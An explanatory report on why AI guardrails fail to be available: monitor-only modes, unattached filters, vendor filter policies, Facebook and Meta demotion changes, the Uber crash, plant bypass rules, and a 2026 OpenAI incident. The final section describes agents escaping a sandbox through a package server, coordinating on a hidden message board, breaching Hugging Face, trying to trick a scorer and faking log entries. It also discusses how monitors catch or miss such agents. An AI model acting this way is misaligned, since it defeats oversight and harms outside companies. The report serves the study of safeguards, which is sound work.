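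Detecting harmful text sooner would reduce users' exposure to it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that moderation models mostly judge complete answers and lose accuracy on unfinished ones. They trained a monitor on labels for individual tokens (words or parts of words) as well as whole answers. It performed about as well as a check of the full answer after seeing, on average, the first 18% of the tokens. But if the service displays text immediately, a user could still see around 180 words of a thousand-word answer before the monitor stops it.

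*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which tries to act earlier by reading an unfinished answer and forecasting whether its likely continuations would be harmful. The evaluation counts on-time interventions separately from unsafe answers the guardrail missed. This is a better measure for streaming than accuracy alone, because a correct verdict can arrive after the user has the harmful text.

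The delay may also come after the alert. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about an AI agent that had reached the public internet from a closed training environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run, which was expected to stop automatically, did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A working automatic stop could have saved hours, compared with only minutes from faster detection.

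### Recording without blocking

In monitor-only mode, a guardrail records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for the AISIX gateway, recommends this mode for trying out a guardrail on real traffic. The operator sees how often the guardrail would have intervened, adjusts any rules that catch too many harmless requests, and then switches it to blocking. This is sensible because a badly tuned guardrail could turn away many legitimate users on its first day, but the operator may never get round to making the switch.

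AISIX blocks by default, but an operator can choose monitor mode instead. In monitor mode, a request that the guardrail would have rejected goes to the model, and the user gets the normal answer. A phone number that the guardrail would have hidden stays visible. If all the guardrails on the model's answers are in monitor mode, AISIX streams each answer as it arrives and checks it only after the stream has ended.

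Monitor mode can still produce many records, which an operator may mistake for protection. AISIX logs each violation as a "monitor hit" with a note that the guardrail would have blocked or masked the content. According to API7, AISIX also records `would_block` when the guardrail couldn't complete its check, with a tag for the cause, such as `custom_timeout`. An operator who counted these entries without reading the tags would count failed checks as harmful requests.

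Monitor mode normally blocks nothing, but AISIX refuses a request it can't decode even when every guardrail is in monitor mode, unless the operator has set them to fail open. An operator who tested the gateway with a garbled request might see the refusal and conclude that the guardrails were blocking, when they would still let through a readable request for explosives.

### Guardrails attached to no traffic

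In AISIX, creating a guardrail and attaching it are separate steps. The attachment specifies whose traffic the guardrail checks, such as everyone who uses a certain model or all members of a team. API7 says that a guardrail with no attachment is "enforced nowhere", and that this is "a valid state rather than an error".

If an administrator deletes the only model that a guardrail covered, the attachment is deleted too, and the guardrail stops checking anything. There is some logic to this, because applying the guardrail to all traffic instead could block users it was never intended for. AISIX labels the guardrail "Not attached" on its dashboard and writes one warning to its log, which a busy operator could easily miss.

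The dashboard attaches a guardrail when the administrator chooses what it should cover, but a program that creates the same guardrail through AISIX's administrative interface has to send a second request to attach it. If the programmer forgets that request, the guardrail is enabled and has the right rules but doesn't check any traffic.

Even an attached guardrail can miss requests that its operator expects it to check. The AISIX gateway lets operators put several models in a group and route requests among them. A guardrail attached to one of those models checks requests that name the model, but not requests that name the group, even if the gateway passes them to the same model. The operator has to attach the guardrail to the group as well.

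A guardrail can also stop checking some requests because of a later change elsewhere in the configuration. Suppose an administrator attaches a guardrail to `openai/*`, an entry that handles requests for any OpenAI model, and another administrator later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`. Requests for that model now go to the new entry, so the guardrail no longer checks them, even though nobody has changed its settings.

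Parashar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that content filters can't be attached to AI agents, only to the model deployments that agents use. An operator who moves an agent to another deployment should therefore check that deployment's filter too.

### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook had a similar failure on a much larger scale in 2021 and 2022, in its ranking of posts rather than in a chatbot. Its News Feed is supposed to show some posts to fewer people without deleting them, which the company calls downranking or demotion. It demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation and posts that its software flags as possibly containing nudity or violence.

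The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes a fault in Facebook's News Feed, drawing on an internal company report. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed, which was distributing posts from repeat offenders instead of suppressing them. They couldn't find the cause, and the surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had existed since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

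The Verge describes the period as six months, although October to 11 March is a little over five at most. According to the internal report, the fault exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", which doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful. The article also reports a rise in views of up to 30%. Its earlier wording, preserved under the headline *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022), applied this figure to dubious posts that fact-checkers had reviewed. After checking with Facebook, The Verge specified that it applied to accounts designated as repeat misinformation offenders.

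Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistent downranking on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He blamed a software bug and said it had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), an article from the news agency AFP, quotes Osborne as saying that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. He said it affected very few views because most posts are never eligible for downranking, and that other demotions, fact-checking labels and the deletion of banned content had continued.

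Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, objected that Osborne gave no data for his claim. The Verge's article also omits how many posts benefited and how many extra views they received. The 30% figure and Meta's reply could both be true. For example, if posts from repeat offenders made up 0.1% of all views, a 30% rise would add only 0.03% to total views. Meta's reply is harder to reconcile with the claim about half of all views, unless the internal report's figure included every view that the fault could have affected. The dates are therefore much better established than the amount of harm.

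### Availability or effectiveness?

Better judgement would not fix most of these failures, so it is more useful to ask whether a correct verdict could have stopped the harm in time than to class them all as failures of effectiveness. That label could apply to every case, because a guardrail existed and didn't stop the harm.

The test is to imagine that the guardrail's judgement had been perfect and everything else had stayed the same, including what the guardrail received, when it ran and what the service did with its verdict. The guardrail was unavailable if the harm would still have happened, and ineffective if perfect judgement would have prevented it.

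NeMo's pattern check was unavailable by this test, because the toolkit did not act on a verdict that was already correct. A guardrail in monitor-only mode is unavailable for every request, and so is one that is not attached to anything. The Facebook fault also made the demotion unavailable, at least for accounts the company had already designated as repeat offenders, though only partially, because the surges came and went. The labels and deletions Meta mentioned may have limited the harm, but they were separate barriers and did not make the demotion more available.

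A guardrail is also unavailable when the evidence never reaches it, though this is less obvious, since a guardrail that receives an empty field and returns "safe" has in a sense given the correct answer. Suppose a user puts a request for explosives in an image. If the framework removes the image before the check, the guardrail is unavailable, because even a perfect classifier would have nothing to find. If the classifier receives the image but can't read the text in it, the problem is effectiveness, and a better classifier would help.

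With asynchronous streaming, whether a guardrail counts as available depends on the harm. If the model reveals somebody's home address, the user has all of it within a few dozen characters. A correct verdict 1,000 characters later is useless, so the guardrail is unavailable for that demand. Instructions for making explosives might run to 6,000 characters and be of little use without the final steps. A filter that recognises them at the start could stop the stream in time, so it is available for that demand. If it recognises them only in the last paragraph, when a better filter would have done so in the first, it is ineffective rather than unavailable.

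## Why do operators switch guardrails off?

Operators usually switch a guardrail off because it slows the service, costs too much to run or blocks legitimate work. Some companies do so because their policy has changed. A filter can also be off because the vendor supplies it off by default. AI developers sometimes remove safeguards to test what a model can do without them.

### Delay and computing cost

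The slowest guardrails are those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed one of these, GuardReasoner, against guardrails that give a verdict directly. The largest version of GuardReasoner wrote about 270 tokens of explanation per decision and took 792 milliseconds. Llama Guard 3 took 29. But GuardReasoner was much better at recognising harmful requests, with an F1 score of 81 against 69. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful items or flags harmless ones.)

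Liu and colleagues' own guardrail, REALGUARD, also reasons before it decides, but in internal numerical states instead of words. A separate small model turns those states into a readable explanation only when needed. The three sizes of REALGUARD took 27, 49 and 57 milliseconds per decision. They were 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner at the same sizes, and their average F1 scores were slightly higher. Liu and colleagues measured time per input in batches of eight, so a user of a busy service could wait longer.

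Few people would notice a 57-millisecond delay in a chat. The delay matters more for an AI agent that needs a check before every action. Over 100 actions, the largest GuardReasoner would add about 79 seconds and the largest REALGUARD about six.

Guardrails also need hardware, which can be expensive. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that need graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips that run most AI models, with simpler ones that run on ordinary processors. The cheapest GPU classifier they fine-tuned cost 45 times as much per request as a support vector machine, an older and much simpler kind of classifier, and another cost 80 times as much.

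An operator could save money by running the simple classifier first and sending only uncertain cases to the GPU classifier. This worked well on attacks that resembled the training data. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, however, the simple classifiers all had F1 scores below 43 and labelled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence. Those attacks would never reach the GPU classifier, so the operator would in effect have switched off the expensive guardrail for many of the attacks it was bought to catch.

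Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published papers on two generations of its guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The paper calls the classifiers "practically viable". A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the added computation and refusals had limited the system's viability.

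Their new system starts with a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra computing power, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that takes more. The whole system used 3.5% as much computing power as the team's version of the earlier classifiers. If the earlier classifiers added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%, though the two papers tested somewhat different systems.

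The cheaper system was also harder to break. Testers tried to make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. Cost is therefore a weaker reason for switching a guardrail off than it was in early 2025, at least for a company that runs its own model. A customer who uses the model through an API normally can't see its internal numbers, so they can't build a probe.

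### Blocked legitimate work

A service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them at the first Anthropic system's rate. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% for the new system, which would mean 500 a day. These refusals probably affect some customers more than others. A company that writes advertisements may never see one, while one that processes police reports or medical notes may see them every day.

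In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) describes this problem from a customer's side. Bell's startup processes sensitive material and had already loosened Microsoft's filter to block only content rated high risk. The filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing objectionable, even after Bell removed every passage that might be misconstrued. Bell asked Microsoft to remove the filtering and reported a few days later that Microsoft had refused.

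An outsider can't check whether the prompt was harmless, and one complaint doesn't show how often this happens. But Microsoft's support staff acknowledge the general problem. Parashar told a customer that the default filters can block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal information. In another thread, a customer was building an agent to detect signs of self-harm and call a tool in response. A self-harm filter was likely to block the messages the agent most needed to read. Parashar replied that the customer could not fully disable the filters and suggested ways to design around them.

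According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, any customer can choose whether the filter blocks content of low, medium or high severity, but two settings require Microsoft's approval. "No filters" blocks nothing, and "Annotate only" is a monitor-only mode that labels harmful content without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers" and says that it is not currently possible to become one. The only reason it gave Bell was "Unmanaged".

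This policy keeps more of Microsoft's traffic behind a filter, but a startup that can't get approval may move to another vendor, or run a freely available model on its own servers without any filter.

Google supplies Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models through its programming interface with the adjustable filters off by default. Developers can turn on separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Some other protections, such as those against content that endangers children, always apply. The adjustable filters were on by default until September 2024, when Google released updated Gemini 1.5 models and said that developers should be able to choose the settings that suited their use.

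That argument is reasonable for developers who know about the settings. A developer who has never opened the settings page may assume the filters are on, particularly after using an older Gemini model. In that developer's application, the filters were never deployed, rather than switched off.

### Meta's misinformation systems

In January 2025, Meta disabled a guardrail that appears to have worked well. On 7 January it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* then reported that Meta had also shut down the systems that limited the reach of false stories there. Citing unnamed sources and an internal document, the article said Meta had told the teams that rank posts to stop penalising misinformation (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2025). A fault had interfered with similar penalties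 on Facebook in 2021 and 2022, but this time Meta removed them deliberately.

Futurism, summarising Platformer's article, reports that the systems were over 90% successful at limiting viral misinformation. If that is right, a hoax that would have reached 100,000 people with the systems on might reach a million with them off. The figure comes second-hand from internal documents, so it is only a rough sign that the systems were effective.

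Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave false positives as the reason for the wider changes. Tech Policy Press quotes him as saying there were "just too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta also restricted its automated filters to illegal and high-severity content, and began waiting for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* accepts that high error rates frustrated Zuckerberg, but adds that he feared retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. Both motives may have played a part, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

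The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no stake in Meta's business, welcomed the company's admission of mistakes (EFF, 2025). It said automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes" and mentioned a report of heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ posts. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions uniformly, not only on topics that were contentious in American politics.

False positives are a better argument for disabling filters that delete posts than for disabling a ranking penalty. A wrongly demoted post stays on the site, where people can still find it. But its author may never learn of the penalty and so be unable to appeal it.

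A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that the January changes had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violating content had stayed rare and largely unchanged in most problem areas. This is some evidence that the filters had been deleting more posts than they needed to. But a company that takes fewer enforcement actions will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Meta had also loosened its rules in January, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer did. The claim is also little evidence about hoaxes, since a false story can spread widely without breaking any of Meta's rules.

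### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software that Uber was still developing was driving the car, a Volvo XC90. Volvo had equipped it with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

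When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It then braked hard only if this would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The worry was understandable, because other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking contributed to any of these crashes. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report as saying that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report shows that this reason explains the limits on Uber's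 own braking better than it explains why Volvo's was off.

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to compensate for both by watching the road, keeping her hands near the wheel and braking when the software did not. On the night of the crash, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited a second, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the impact.

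She was a weak replacement for automatic braking, and Uber had made her task harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees. Uber then cut this to one, on the grounds that a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events. The change allowed it to run more cars. The software gave no warning when it began to suppress braking. A camera filmed the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. After the crash, investigators found that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone.

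Volvo's braking would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a test track with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

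The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the disabled braking, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. It separately found that disabling Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities" had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with Volvo's braking switched on. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority. The incompatibility was real, but the companies solved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

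### When is switching off reasonable?

A guardrail can block too many legitimate requests to justify the few harmful answers it prevents. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and the main model refuses nine of the ten. Even a guardrail that caught every harmful request would stop only one more harmful answer a day. If it also refused 3,800 legitimate requests a day, it would be worth keeping on only if the operator thought one harmful answer was worse than 3,800 refusals. As with the choice between failing open and failing closed, that depends on how serious the harm is. If the guardrail only catches crude jokes, the operator would do better to switch it off and spend the money elsewhere.

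The usual objection is that the calculation assumes the main model refuses the requests a guardrail catches as often as it refuses other harmful requests. A model that refuses nine out of ten harmful requests in ordinary traffic may refuse none from an attacker who has spent a week finding a prompt that works. Operators add guardrails largely because of such attackers. Before relying on other barriers, an operator should therefore remove the guardrail in a test and try attacks that it has stopped. A high refusal rate on those attacks would be good evidence that the service can manage without the guardrail.

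Operators also rarely need to remove the whole guardrail. Bell's company might need a model that processes descriptions of violence, but not one that gives out bomb recipes. The operator could turn off one category for one customer, raise a blocking threshold or exempt a single application. These changes still reduce protection, but they affect far fewer requests. Uber could not divide up Volvo's braking as neatly, so the quality of the replacement mattered more.

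### How process plants control a bypass

Chemical plants also often have to disable safety devices, because technicians need to test and repair them, and stopping the whole plant each time would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers call this a bypass. Plants allow bypasses under rules that would have exposed several weaknesses in Uber's arrangement.

Suppose technicians want to repair a switch that stops a pump when a tank is full. Before they disconnect it, someone responsible for safety must authorise the work, naming the device and giving the reason. The shift that wants to keep pumping should not make this decision.

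The plant then needs a compensating measure, such as a worker who watches a separate level gauge and stops the pump by hand at an agreed height. This works only if the gauge doesn't depend on the broken switch and the worker has time to act before the tank overflows. IEC 61511, the process industry standard, allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

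The authorisation also has a time limit, perhaps the end of the shift. If the repair takes longer, the plant must stop the pump or get fresh approval. Staff record the bypass in a log so that the next shift doesn't rely on a switch that is out of service. The technicians test the switch after reconnecting it. At the Buncefield fuel depot, staff had not put a switch back correctly after maintenance. A proper test might have revealed the mistake before the tank overflowed.

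Under such rules, Uber would have needed to show that one person with no warning from the software could replace automatic braking. Removing the second employee would have required a new analysis, because it weakened the compensating measure while the bypass was still in force. Uber may not have had anyone who could do that analysis, since the NTSB found that its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing.

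### What have AI developers adopted?

Among the guardrails discussed so far, Microsoft's approval route comes closest to a process plant's rules. The customer needs Microsoft's agreement to bypass the filter. The "Annotate only" setting lets the customer keep a record of what the filter would have blocked. Microsoft also monitors its service for abuse. This could be a compensating measure, although it may detect a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

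A plant's approval depends on what will protect people while the device is off. The reason Microsoft gave Bell concerned the company's status as a customer and didn't mention Bell's intended use or any replacement for the filter. A careful startup therefore couldn't apply, even though a managed customer with no other safeguards could at least do so. Microsoft may ask about safeguards once an eligible customer applies, but its public description of the two settings doesn't mention a compensating measure or an expiry date.

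Meta's decision was a permanent change of policy, so a time limit would have made little sense, but we can still ask about compensating measures. Meta planned to replace its fact-checkers with "community notes", which users write and attach to misleading posts. Notes can correct a false story for people who see them, but they don't stop it from spreading in the meantime. According to Platformer, how much they help is an open question.

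AI companies may have stricter internal procedures than they publish. If they don't, a time limit would be the easiest rule to add, because software can enforce it. A gateway could store an end date with every exemption and switch the guardrail back on when that date arrives. It should warn the customer a few days before, since filters that suddenly return could stop legitimate work. An end date would also make the operator reconsider its reason for switching the guardrail off. A company that disabled a classifier in 2025 because it raised computing costs by a quarter might find a much cheaper one a year later.

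Compensating measures are harder to choose because the best one depends on why the guardrail is off. If it is too slow, a smaller classifier could cover the most dangerous categories. If it blocks legitimate work, the operator could run it in monitor-only mode and have staff review the flagged answers, provided the staff can act before anyone is harmed. When the operator turns the guardrail back on, it should send a harmless test message through every affected surface and check that the guardrail blocks it.

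## What part did absent guardrails play in the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test lacked several guardrails that OpenAI uses in its commercial products, some of which would probably have stopped the agents or raised an alarm. But other barriers were in place and failed, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

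*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems by themselves from start to finish. It is also the best documented. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint investigation.

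### From the first warning to the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach a package server that OpenAI ran to supply them with software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in earlier training runs had been misusing this server since May, first to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet.

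| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff investigate and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity brings down the package server. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and restart the tests |
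| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests and connect them to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. Greenblatt (2026), in Redwood's summary of the findings, reports that the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

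### Which barriers were missing?

Half of the barriers that might have prevented the breach were absent from the test. The others were too weak or produced a warning that staff misjudged.

| Barrier | State when needed | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Production cyber classifiers | Deliberately off | Availability |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Not applied to the test | Availability |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Not running on the test | Availability |
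| The models' own refusals | Deliberately reduced | Effectiveness |
| Network isolation | In place, but agents got round it | Effectiveness |
| Alert of 27 June | Raised and investigated, but staff let the run continue | Judgement of the staff |

OpenAI's commercial service uses classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and block them before they reach the model. In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had run ExploitGym without these classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability. No harmful action by an agent could therefore have triggered them, just as if they had crashed.

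The test also lacked "auto-review", a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex. With auto-review, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent takes it, and either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round security. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors already covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI gives a reason for leaving the classifiers off. It doesn't directly explain why the monitors didn't run, though it remarks that it had concentrated them on coding rather than research. Their absence seems to have been a gap in coverage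 rather than a decision about this test.

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, but a small minority of the agents that found the message board still declined to take part. One described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. The share might have been lower among agents that had not already spent hours on a forbidden board.

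Network isolation was in place and sometimes worked. On 9 July it stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package server, using a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. It seems more accurate to say that the agents defeated a barrier than that there was a gap in coverage. A route to the internet did run through the server, but OpenAI had intended to control that route by limiting the server to software packages.

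The alert of 27 June shows that a working detector is not enough. The security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the terms used earlier for barriers, the failure came at "decide", after "detect" had worked. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but the staff may have thought signs of hacking were normal in a test of hacking. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning would be most useful for understanding the decision to let the run continue.

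Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests OpenAI started on or after 7 July. What staff learned in June mattered more. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the server's collapse on 5 July. They approved a restart after fixing the flaws they knew of, and agents were back on the internet within a day or so.

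OpenAI lists no further alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own research systems. A faster way to shut down tests could have reduced that damage, but the delay did not affect Hugging Face.

### Would the production guardrails have stopped it?

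OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Its evidence includes a counterfactual replay, in which it used records of the incident to test whether a guardrail that was absent at the time would have raised an alarm. OpenAI did this work itself and published no false alarm rates.

OpenAI says only that the cyber classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. That is plausible but reveals little about the breach. ExploitGym tasks require a model to attack software, so a classifier that blocks cyberattacks should flag even an agent that is taking the test honestly, and it would have prevented the breach largely by stopping the test.

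METR did not assess the classifiers, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. When its investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident records, they ran into problems with the model's cyber classifiers and could work properly only after OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers. This suggests that the classifiers react to such material, and that they can obstruct legitimate security work.

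The replay of auto-review is better evidence, because OpenAI ran it on records of agents involved in the incident. The technical report calls these tests "preliminary experiments" and says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI's blog post of the same day is vaguer, referring to "a multitude" of dangerous actions. Neither document gives the number of records or explains how OpenAI chose them.

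Even a good result on old records can't show what the agents would have done after a block. If auto-review catches 90% of dangerous actions and a blocked agent keeps trying others, the agent has an 88% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The agents in this incident were persistent and shared what worked, so they might have done better. But an early block could also have discouraged an agent or kept it from learning something it needed later.

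One miss lets an attacker past a guardrail that only blocks, but the odds favour the defenders if a person sees the flags, because a single catch is enough to alert staff. At the same 90% rate, auto-review would almost certainly catch at least one of the 20 actions, unless they share some feature that it can't recognise. In an unattended test nobody is there to confirm or refuse an action, so the benefit would depend on whether OpenAI had sent the flags to someone with the authority to stop the run.

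OpenAI also created a test of how often models compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. (The technical report names ChatGPT as the product in one place and Codex in another.) This is striking because instructions require almost nothing compared with a classifier. But the 100x figure may be the best case, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the test included a message board full of other agents' discoveries.

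It is also unclear which model OpenAI tested. OpenAI had shut down all work with the main research model by 25 July and told METR that its own researchers could no longer use it. The hundredfold reduction may therefore have been measured on a different model, perhaps one that was less persistent to begin with.

### Would the new monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running in July.

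The dates make this plausible. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came about 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. During that time, the agents' reasoning was usually explicit. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor looking for forbidden communication would have had many chances to find it.

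Even if the page had come 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, it would have been too late to protect everyone. Agents had already broken into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal about 44 hours before the breach.

OpenAI's claim is also about a different monitor from the one it had in July. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It is unclear how much of that tuning went into the deployed system, but a monitor adjusted after an incident should do well on records of that incident. To find out what difference the gap in coverage made, OpenAI would need to replay the monitor as it was in early July. It reported no such replay and doesn't say which records its claim is based on.

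The missing false alarm rate matters more here than in most settings because the agents were supposed to be hacking. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 1%, staff would get 200 false alarms. Investigating these at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and the genuine alarm could be anywhere in the queue. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, staff would get two false alarms, and OpenAI's claim would be much more impressive.

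An alert also helps only if somebody stops the test in response. On 27 June staff received a warning, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. They might have done the same on 8 July, although an alert containing the agents' plans would have been harder to dismiss than a report of unusual network traffic.

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have checked the replays. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs. Greenblatt adds that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings" but does not say whether the replays were among them.

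The questions METR agreed on with OpenAI limited its review more than the agreed dates did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while METR says it began on 26 June, which would include the alert of 27 June. But METR was not asked to judge OpenAI's response to that alert, and nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether planned countermeasures would work, but its agreement with OpenAI left most of that out.

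A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, argued that OpenAI should give investigators the kind of access that the NTSB has after a crash. After the Uber crash, an outside organisation tested Volvo's disabled braking on a track, but no outside group has done the equivalent for OpenAI's replays. One could do so by running July's monitor on the incident records and a large sample of honest ExploitGym runs, then publishing both sets of results.

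Such a group would need to be careful with the records, because METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR received different logs. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it found no sign that agents wanted to alter their reasoning. A replay based on the reasoning is therefore probably sound, but one based only on recorded actions could miss something.

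### The case for testing without classifiers

OpenAI had a good reason to remove the classifiers. With them on, a low ExploitGym score might mean that the model was bad at hacking or that the classifier had interrupted it. OpenAI uses these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If it underestimated the model's ability, it might release the model with safeguards that were too weak, and attackers who got past the classifier could then use the model's full ability. The same argument applies to reducing refusals.

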